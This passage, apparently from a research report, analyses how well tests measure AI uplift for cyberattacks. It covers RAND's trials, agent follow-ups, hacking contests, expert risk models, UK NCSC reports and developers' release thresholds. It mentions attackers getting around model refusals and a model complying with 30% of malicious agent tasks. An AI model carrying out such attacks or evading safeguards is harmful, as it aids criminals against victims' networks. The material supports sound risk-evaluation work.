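Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request. Of those, 40% had to send three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient.

RAND's estimates therefore apply to models that sometimes refuse, as commercial chatbots do. Uplift could be larger for an attacker who knows how to get around the safeguards or who downloads a model without them. Automated tests with the safeguards off can't measure this, because they don't involve a person using the model.

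Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't could give a misleading estimate of how much refusals reduce success. Someone who gets further into an attack probably makes more alarming requests, and so meets more refusals. Refusals could then correlate with success even if each one lowered the participant's chances. A better design would randomly assign some people to a third group that uses the same models with safeguards off. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much uplift the safeguards prevent.

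### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND later tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In June 2026, RAND reported that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding. In the original trial, participants almost never completed the harder challenges, even with eight hours and a chatbot.

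Nobody randomised any new participants, so strictly speaking the follow-up measured autonomous capability. Getting from there to uplift takes an assumption about what a novice would do with the agent:

P(novice succeeds) = P(novice gets the agent running properly) × P(agent succeeds)

If the agent nearly always succeeds and 60% of novices can install it and give it a sensible instruction, about 60% of novices will complete a hard chain. Almost none did so without AI, so the uplift would be close to 60 percentage points. The 60% is a guess, and RAND acknowledges that some non-technical people may find installing Claude Code daunting. The researchers also knew that the challenges were solvable and could recognise a stuck process, which a novice might mistake for a dead end. Still, the uplift would be near zero only under a very pessimistic assumption about how many novices could use the agent.

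A new trial to check this could be small, since large effects are easy to detect. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 60% with it, a trial with 15 people per group has almost a 90% chance of finding a significant difference.

RAND changed both the model and the interface, so the follow-up can't show how much each contributed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the interface matters. In a 24-hour university hacking competition with 17 new challenges, 41 players used an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and its model use cost $96.

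Tang and colleagues concluded that the players were often the bottleneck. Many gave the assistant too little context or wrote poor prompts, and less skilled players tended to repeat a request in the hope of a better answer. An agent that directs itself avoids these problems. Some players said refusals were the most frustrating part of using the assistant, while the agents didn't have the same difficulties. The second-place result slightly overstates the agents' performance, because it comes from the best of 12 combinations of agent and model. The study also had no randomly assigned group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped the players. But it suggests that a person with a chatbot can do worse than a similar model working alone. If so, a chatbot trial will understate what the person could gain from an agent.

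The follow-up also shows how quickly a trial's findings can go out of date. The last participants finished in January 2026, RAND dates the capabilities in its follow-up to April, and it published the trial in late May. The trial's finding about the harder chains still holds for 2025 chatbots, but by publication it no longer described the AI available to novices. AISI estimated in February that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple in the eight months between the trial's start and its publication.

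An evaluator can rerun a quiz on a new model in an afternoon, but a trial needs new participants each time, because the old ones have already seen the tasks. Rerunning only the agents, as RAND did, takes less work and can show whether an old result still holds. Once an agent solves every task, a new trial needs harder tasks as well as new participants, because a better model could hardly help anyone who already has Claude Code on the original chains.

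### Hacking teams that chose whether to use AI

Competitions attract many more people than trials, and some now allow AI. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice and training, ran a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. In its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, the company compares 120 AI teams with 958 human-only teams and describes the contest as the largest controlled comparison of its kind. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

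Everyone faced the same challenges, but nobody randomly assigned the teams. AI and human teams entered separate versions of the contest, according to *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by an entrant who came fifth in the AI version. 0ca used a self-built hacking agent, ran it on several machines at once, and spent the contest launching runs and prompting agents to continue after they stopped. The prizes were credits for using AI models. An AI contest like this attracts people who already build such tools, while anyone curious could enter the human version and leave after one failed attempt. This difference in entrants alone could explain much of the gap between 73% and 46%.

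The strongest hackers may instead have preferred to compete without AI, in which case the comparison would understate uplift. Nobody knows how the AI teams would have done without AI, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. It is also unclear what NeuroGrid compared. Hack The Box calls its AI teams "AI-augmented", but 0ca says that the agent solved its challenges without manual intervention, so at least one team was close to an autonomous agent.

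Hack The Box reports that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams, but the average solve rates it reports, 27% and 16%, give a ratio of only 1.7. The larger figure is the average of the ratios for each challenge, so rarely solved challenges can have a large effect on it. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 0.5% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges overall.

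The 3.2 figure fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. If this means the top 5% on each side, the lower figure is based on only about six AI teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were eight times as many human teams, so we'd expect the best human team to do better even if the two groups were equally good. The results on speed are also unclear. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

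A later event shows self-selection more directly. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, only 54 teams at its 2026 competition for company security teams had registered accounts for AI agents, but they included 17 of the top 25 teams. The company says this doesn't prove the agents caused the strong results. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who brought agents needed help the least.

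Organisers could turn such a contest into a trial by letting teams register first and then drawing lots to decide which teams may use AI. Teams not allowed to use it might drop out or cheat. The organisers would therefore have to count the dropouts, and could offer everyone AI in a second round.

### A laboratory trial in biology

The clearest case of strong test scores without measured uplift comes from biology. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge and problem-solving. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models helped beginners do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks that model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three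 core tasks.

| | RAND's cyber trial | Biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices and technical people | People with little laboratory experience |
| Control group | No AI | Internet with AI tools blocked |
| Time | Eight hours | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Safeguards | Half of AI users met refusals | Safety classifiers switched off |
| Main difficulty | Computer work | Physical work by hand |

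Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, so the training couldn't favour one group. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before marking them, and the markers did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Like RAND's harder chains, the core tasks were so difficult that few people succeeded, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

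Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, by a measure that includes people who never succeeded. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for beginners who use them as these participants did.

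Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between written test scores and laboratory results. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. For example, participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but chose the right ones about as often. Second, participants may not have made full use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

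The choice of outcome also matters here. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in a separate AISI study, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. Writing a plan is much closer to what a chatbot does than handling cells is. The article also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, so the small benefit in Hong and colleagues' trial may not hold for other tasks or newer models.

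The biology result is a reason not to infer uplift from a quiz, but it is a poor guide to how much AI helps with hacking. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text doesn't. However good the advice, a beginner still has to handle the cells. In a cyberattack, nearly all the work happens on a computer, and an agent like the one in RAND's follow-up can do it for the beginner.

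## Linking test scores to attacks in the world

Help with one step of an attack hardly changes the outcome if a different step usually stops the attacker. Suppose a small criminal group wants to break into a company, lock its files and demand a ransom. The table gives an invented chance of success for each step, assuming the group has completed the earlier ones.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
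| 1. Find a company with an exposed web application | 0.90 |
| 2. Recognise which known flaw the application has | 0.80 |
| 3. Write an exploit that works on it | 0.05 |
| 4. Spread from the web server to the company's files | 0.70 |
| 5. Lock the files and collect the ransom | 0.60 |

The group has to get through all five steps, so its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 1.5%. A model that knows a lot about software flaws might raise the second step from 0.8 to 0.95, which increases the overall chance to about 1.8%. A model that raises the third step from 0.05 to 0.30 increases it to about 9%.

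Improving a step with success chance p can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p. That limit is 1.25 for the second step, which has an 80% chance of success, and 20 for the third, which has a 5% chance. The third step is the bottleneck, and knowledge helps greatly there only if the step is hard because the group lacks knowledge. That might be the case if the group has never heard of the technique it needs. If the group knows the technique but can't get its code to run, a better explanation adds little. Most WMDP-Cyber questions concern steps like the third, but a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to help anyone complete such a step.

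Removing one bottleneck makes improvements in the other steps matter more. Raising the second step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 1.7 percentage points to the overall chance once the third step is at 0.30, compared with 0.3 points before the third step improved.

The bottleneck also depends on what else the attacker can do. Suppose the group can buy a stolen password that gets it into the same server 25% of the time, independently of the exploit. Its chance at the third step is then 0.05 + 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.29, and its overall chance is 8.7% without any AI. If the model raises the exploit's chance to 0.30, the overall chance rises to 14.4%, which is only 1.7 times as high, compared with six times for the first group.

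### Google's basket of attacks

Real bottlenecks don't come with numbers attached, so somebody has to work out where they are. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from a record of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected from more than 20 countries. They combined it with incident databases and advice from experts, and chose seven types of attack chain:

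- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compare this set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They want to track how AI changes the cost of each stage of each attack, by which they mean the time, effort and knowledge required and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. A knowledge test bears directly only on the knowledge required.

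The hours spent on each step of an attack add up, whereas the chances of success at each step multiply, but bottlenecks matter in much the same way. If an attacker needs 60 hours to find a weakness, 25 to write the exploit and 15 for other tasks, a model that does those other tasks instantly saves 15% of the time, while one that only halves the search for a weakness saves 30%.

With outside organisations, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges aimed at the costly stages. Some required the model to exploit a single target, some to avoid detection by security software, and others to work through a small simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a Google model that is now long out of date, solved 12 of the 50, with a limit of 30 commands per attempt. Its results varied a lot by skill:

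| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and tracing | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting weaknesses | 6% |

The overall figure of 24% would have hidden these differences. The 6% is the most relevant figure for the criminal group with no stolen passwords. However, the researchers attribute part of the 40% to tasks on avoiding detection rarely needing a long series of exactly correct commands, so the ranking in the table partly reflects task length. The paper also reports that none of the 12 hard challenges were solved, although its list of successes includes one with a 10% success rate.

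Many of the published examples of attackers using AI models are requests for information, such as research on known flaws, commands for managing a Windows network, or ways to phish Gmail users. Attackers evidently want knowledge from these models, which is a point in favour of knowledge tests. But a request doesn't show that the answer helped, or that it helped more than a web search would have. At least some of the examples come from Google's monitoring of how known state-backed groups used Gemini, so they may leave out attackers whom Google hasn't identified or who prefer other models.

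Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining the results into one score for how much a model reduces attackers' costs. But their figures for Gemini are solve rates, and the model worked without a human attacker. Converting a solve rate into hours saved would require knowing how a person uses a model that succeeds occasionally.

### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) links benchmark performance to financial losses. It presents risk models for nine scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from hobbyists who send fake emails to spies working for the most capable states. The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving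 between machines.

They reviewed 24 sets of cyber tests, including CyberMetric, SecEval, CTIBench and SECURE, and rejected most, often because multiple-choice questions are unrealistic. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, whose tasks are based on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Only one scenario has estimates from human experts. In it, a group in the middle of the five-level scale of attackers breaks into a small company through an internet-facing application. The group both steals and locks the company's data, then demands a ransom. The route from a score to the harm has four stages:

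1. The researchers rank tasks by difficulty and represent a model's ability by the hardest one it can solve. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench, they used a task called Labyrinth Linguist.
2. Experts estimate what each part of the scenario would look like if attackers had a model of that ability. The parts include the chance of success for each tactic, the number of groups, how often they attack and the damage they do.
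3. The chances for the separate tactics are multiplied, as in the five-step chain.
4. The result is multiplied by the number of groups, the attacks per group each year and the damage per successful attack.

With invented numbers and the chain from before, the last stage might look like this:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
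| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1.5% | 9.1% | × 6 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $6 million | $72 million | × 11.9 |

The sixfold increase in the chance of success accounts for only part of the rise. The model also attracts new groups and lets each group attack more often. A test of success on one target doesn't measure this uplift in scale.

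Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of ten factors and five levels of ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers online and made all the estimates again. A computer drew thousands of random values from their ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

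Multiplying so many estimates makes errors grow quickly. If an expert overestimates each of the ten factors by 20%, the damage estimate will be 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the true value. Random errors would partly cancel, but optimism or pessimism shared across the estimates would not.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the simulated one.

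In the models, the AI of 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It reduced risk in the other two, spying by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the reduction comes from how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, the average of the distribution is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the range. Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attacks a year, with a range of 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to 8 to 16, the average falls to 12, so the estimated risk almost halves even though the best guess is a fifth higher.

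### What supports the experts' estimates

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are no objectively verifiable data linking benchmark performance to uplift in any of their factors. Most of their checks therefore compare one judgement with another. The nine experts discussed their differences, the researchers compared the simulated experts with the human ones, and another specialist checked the simulated estimates for implausible values. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, such agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. A language model trained on the same security literature that the experts have read may also make the same mistakes.

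A careful expert who disagrees with the group should usually give a wider range, but the nine experts varied in how closely they followed this pattern. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate for a world with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

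There is still a good case for the exercise. Anyone who treats a benchmark score as a sign of danger is already making this inference, usually without writing down the steps. If two people write down explicit numbers, they may find that they disagree only about the third step, which one puts at 0.30 and the other at 0.10. That disagreement explains why their overall estimates are 9% and 3%, and they can look for evidence on it. Murray and colleagues offer their results for this purpose and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

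Parts of the mapping from test scores to attacks can be tested. Researchers could take a study like RAND's trial, show experts only the models' benchmark results, and ask them to predict how participants would do. Experts who predicted well would deserve more weight on questions no trial can answer, such as how many criminals would take up ransomware.

The saturated ability level in the risk models describes an AI that can solve very hard tasks from both benchmarks. This level was hypothetical in 2025. Once AI systems reach it, researchers could in principle compare the predicted damage with real losses. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, however, because the risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond to it.

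### Attacks reported in late 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and defence within months. Software makers then released security fixes at record rates. But on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

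The same article reports that in security evaluations that summer, AI models built by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. This unplanned evidence shows that models can also break into targets that weren't built for a test. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody chose the targets as a sample or counted the ones the models failed to breach.

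The next report was the annual review of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published on 3 November. The NCSC's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents and said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC forecasts that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

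Three weeks later, the agency's assessment had changed. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software frameworks that let AI agents run hacking tools, originally built for companies that test their own defences. They ran the frameworks on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

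The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents added speed, low cost and thoroughness, and could find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. This looks like uplift in speed and scale. It also suggests that these attacks were limited more by the patient work required than by knowledge of rare techniques. If so, a quiz about such techniques would have been a poor guide to the uplift.

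The reports from early and late November don't necessarily conflict. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays flat if attackers who would have struck anyway switch to AI. For example, if 50 of 1,000 attacks use AI in August and 200 of 1,000 do in November, AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled but the monthly total hasn't changed. Victims may also have discovered or reported attacks from September and October only later. The published accounts don't include a figure for the rise, so it's impossible to tell how much either explanation matters.

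On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in response to news that two OpenAI models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's assessment that the latest models could "possibly – perhaps likely" compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The agency expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027. It cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and thinks such attacks would probably be detectable.

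This statement is an expert extrapolation from a test, like the estimates in the risk models. It isn't independent evidence about attacks, so using it to validate the range would be circular.

### Why incident counts can't yet validate a test

The natural criterion for a test of attacking skill is success in real attacks. But the number of recorded attacks depends on much more than what a model can do:

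recorded AI-assisted attacks = attempts × chance of success × share that victims notice and report × share that investigators link to AI

The last two terms can change even if the attacks don't. If investigators recognise AI use in 10% of cases one month and in 30% the next, after some publicity, the count triples. The frameworks the NCSC described are noisy and easy to detect, so the counts probably include clumsy attackers more often than careful ones.

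The number of attempted attacks depends on attackers' motives, which change for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments can vary greatly from year to year. A fall in payments could reduce attacks even as models become better at them.

Differences in access to models can hide a test's value. Suppose a closed model scores 95% on a hacking test and has strong safeguards, while an open model scores 70% and has none. Attackers will mostly use the open model. An analyst who compared the two scores with the number of attacks would find that the lower-scoring model was used in more attacks, and might wrongly conclude that the test was worthless.

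Price has a similar effect. An attacker with $1,000 would expect four successes from a model that costs $100 per target and succeeds 40% of the time. A less capable model that costs $2 per target and succeeds only 3% of the time would give 15, nearly four times as many.

Defenders also make it harder to link scores to attacks, because they react to test results and use the same models. If companies fix their systems because of a high score, the attacks it predicted may never happen. The record number of security fixes in 2026 may be partly due to AI's ability to find flaws, which could show up in repairs before it shows up in attacks.

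The timing of attacks alone can't show whether multiple-choice scores measure offensive uplift either. Scores on nearly every test rise with each generation of models, so a rise in attacks since September would match the rise in scores on a security quiz, a hacking test or even a chemistry quiz about equally well. No one appears to have compared individual models' scores with the outcomes of attacks that used those models.

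### Data that could link scores to outcomes

Developers can see some of what attackers ask their models to do, and victims can see some of what happens to their networks, but few people see both. A useful incident record would list the model and version, the framework around it, the steps the AI carried out and the defences it met. It would also have to include failed attacks, because without them a model that succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts looks the same as one that succeeded in 50 of 10,000.

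Decoy systems would avoid the reporting problem. Researchers could put the same deliberately weak servers online every month and record every attempt to break in. Since the defences would stay fixed, an increase in successful attacks couldn't come from companies neglecting their security. Identifying the model behind an attack would still be difficult, and skilled attackers might recognise the decoys.

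An experiment with consenting companies would come closest to providing a real-world outcome to compare test scores with. Suppose the owners of 400 networks authorised attacks, and organisers randomly assigned one of five models to attack each network. With 80 networks per model, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two models with success rates of 20% and 40%. Motive, access and reporting would be the same for every model, the organisers could set equal budgets, and the models would face the companies' own defences.

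A study would need about 29 models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and success, so five would be too few. If each model attacked 80 different networks, the study would need more than 2,300 networks, or fewer if several models attacked each one in turn. If all the models were also tested beforehand on a multiple-choice quiz, a set of hacking puzzles and a cyber range, researchers could compare how well each score predicted success. Measuring uplift would also require comparing people who attacked some of the networks with AI to people who attacked similar networks without it.

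## How test scores are used in decisions to release a model

Developers can't wait for an experiment on thousands of networks, so they use the scores they have to decide whether to release a model. They might release a model that gives attackers substantial help, and other people would suffer the damage. Or they might hold back a model that would have done little harm, depriving customers of a useful product that security staff would have used to fix their own systems.

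How sure a developer needs to be depends on the relative cost of these mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would help attackers more than the developer is willing to accept. Holding the model back has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of releasing a dangerous model > (1 − p) × cost of holding back a safe one

If releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer should withhold any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two developers who agree that a model has a 25% chance of being dangerous could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions. Milder measures, such as filters on risky requests, have smaller downsides than withholding a model, so they make sense at lower probabilities.

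A quiz can measure knowledge very accurately and still be useless for this decision if the score hardly changes p.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Several developers have published frameworks that describe in advance which abilities would trigger more testing or stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026. The table summarizes one threshold per company, although some have several.

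| Company | What would cross the threshold | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enabling a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Uplift |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift |
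| Meta | Automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice | Autonomous capability |
| Microsoft (high) | Meaningful uplift to people of low to medium skill in highly disruptive attacks | Uplift |
| OpenAI (high) | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Autonomous capability |

No quiz tests any of these conditions directly. In the companies' lists, the level closest to what a quiz measures is Microsoft's "low", which describes a model that can answer questions about security threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. AISI's Zero Energy range comes much closer than a quiz to testing the conditions set by Meta and OpenAI, although the models tested on it started from a favourable position inside the network.

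The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have no shared definition of "significant" or "meaningful" uplift. Companies could therefore disagree about whether the 18-point gain among novices in RAND's trial is significant. It is also unclear whether to measure uplift per attacker or in total across all attackers. A one-point uplift for 10,000 would-be attackers adds 100 successful attacks, while an 18-point uplift for 100 of them adds 18.

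The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence because a single test rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests focusing on bottlenecks such as finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malware or moving through a network. It considers the field too young to say how much evidence is enough.

### Amazon's decision on Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite with knowledge tests and Cybench, then had experts try the model on Hack The Box's simulated networks, including private challenges with no published solutions. The model first worked alone. Where it failed, the testers gave it more context, and in a final phase a person worked alongside it. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the model did not cross Amazon's critical threshold.

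The knowledge scores were high but seem to have had no effect on this decision. Amazon didn't count them against the model, and its report doesn't specify a score that would have raised concern.

The hands-on evidence supports the conclusion, but not firmly. If experts can't find valuable new flaws with a model's help, a beginner is unlikely to find any. But Krishna and colleagues don't state whether the experts found any, how many experts took part or how many tasks they attempted. They describe a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline". This probably means the model improved on human results by less than 10%, but it could also mean the model came within 10% of matching them, which would be less reassuring.

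The wording of the threshold also changes. At the start of the cyber section, the threshold is enabling a "non-expert" to discover and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research allow. The conclusion refers instead to "moderately skilled actors" and "novel" vulnerabilities, which is closer to Amazon's framework. The change in skill level matters little, because a model that can't help a moderately skilled person reach the threshold probably can't help a non-expert reach it either. The word "novel" matters more, because the NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 exploited no new weaknesses. A model could therefore make such attacks much easier without crossing a threshold that covers only new weaknesses.

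Amazon had stronger evidence on uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An outside company, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that the model meaningfully improved the planning of radiological attacks. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. None of the automated tests in the report covered radiological weapons, so Amazon could have missed this uplift without the human study. The report describes no similar study for cyber.

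### xAI's decision on Grok 4.20

xAI included WMDP-Cyber in Grok 4.20's table of results, but the card's section on cybersecurity discusses only Cybench. It concludes that the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench and so probably doesn't substantially increase risk.

Cybench is the better of the two tests for this purpose, but the conclusion also assumes that attackers can already use an equally capable model just as easily. It further assumes that the risk from existing models is acceptable, since matching a dangerous model does not show that a new one is safe.

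The first assumption depends on safeguards as well as ability. Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chats, but it had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. If the leading models refuse more often, a slightly weaker model that complies could be more useful to attackers, but the card gives no AgentHarm results for other companies' models.

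Comparing each new model with the frontier also leaves out how risk accumulates across models. Suppose each capable model has an independent 20% chance of having safeguards that attackers can easily get around. The chance that at least one model has such safeguards is 20% with one model on the market and 74% with six (1 − 0.8⁶), even if the last five are no more capable than the first.

In biology and chemistry, Grok 4.20 matched or outperformed human baselines on written tests of knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and xAI responded by adding filters for restricted knowledge. The model card reports no such response to the WMDP-Cyber score and gives no human baseline for it.

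xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) has a similar imbalance. It lists both WMDP and Cybench as tests for malicious use, but its only numerical limit in that area is that models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, the company relied on its models' basic training to refuse clearly criminal requests. Its reason was that outside testers had found the models less able than a human professional on attacks that link many exploits. This is a better argument than a comparison with other AI models, because it uses a fixed standard. Still, a model can be worse than a professional and help a beginner a great deal.

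### Which tests the companies report

SpaceXAI's cards from summer 2026 rely more on practical tests. In the Grok 4.5 card, the main measure of hacking ability is CyberGym, in which an agent reproduces crashes and builds exploits for known flaws. The other cyber test, HackerBench, consists of hacking tasks, but the company uses it to report how often the model complies with requests it should refuse and how often it refuses harmless ones.

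The Grok 4.5 card omits WMDP-Cyber, but xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published a month later, includes it again under biology and chemistry. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the WMDP-Cyber score rose by about seven points to 90.1%, while the CyberGym score rose by less than one point.

In the introduction to that section, xAI writes that the model's dual-use knowledge is below its safety thresholds, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". The company presumably had biology and chemistry in mind. For cyber, this reasoning would be weak, because a score of 90% does not indicate limited knowledge, and trained people need a model's knowledge least.

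xAI also concludes that Grok 4.6's cyber gains are mostly in defence and not in complete attacks. The scores partly support this. The model improved by 9.3 points at fixing insecure code and by 4.6 points at exploiting known flaws in web applications. But the card gives no capability score for a complete attack. Outside evaluators who had an unrestricted version agreed with the company's findings, according to the card, which doesn't include their figures.

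The two cards also show how easily comparisons with the frontier can change. In July, Grok 4.5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, 80.4% to 73.7%. In August, the company put GPT-5.5 ahead, 81.8% to 79.0%. It took other developers' scores from those developers' system cards, and differences in agents, budgets or safeguards could explain a change of this size. A company that judges risk by whether its model is ahead of the frontier could therefore reach a different conclusion even if the models hadn't changed.

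Other developers varied in which tests they reported in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members cited, and Amazon is the only member listed for CyberMetric, SECURE and CTIBench. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included a knowledge test, but the Forum lists only capture-the-flag tasks for its later Gemini 3 Pro report. The Forum describes these lists as incomplete, so they are only a rough guide to what developers reported.

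Practical tests don't solve the problem for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin sells testing by AI agents, so it has an interest in this view, but AISI had a similar experience with its own tasks.

### A quiz as a first screen

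Li and colleagues suggested using a knowledge score to decide which models need fuller testing. For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the knowledge test flags 95% of these but also 70% of the others, because many harmless models know a lot about security.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Not dangerous | 560 | 240 | 800 |
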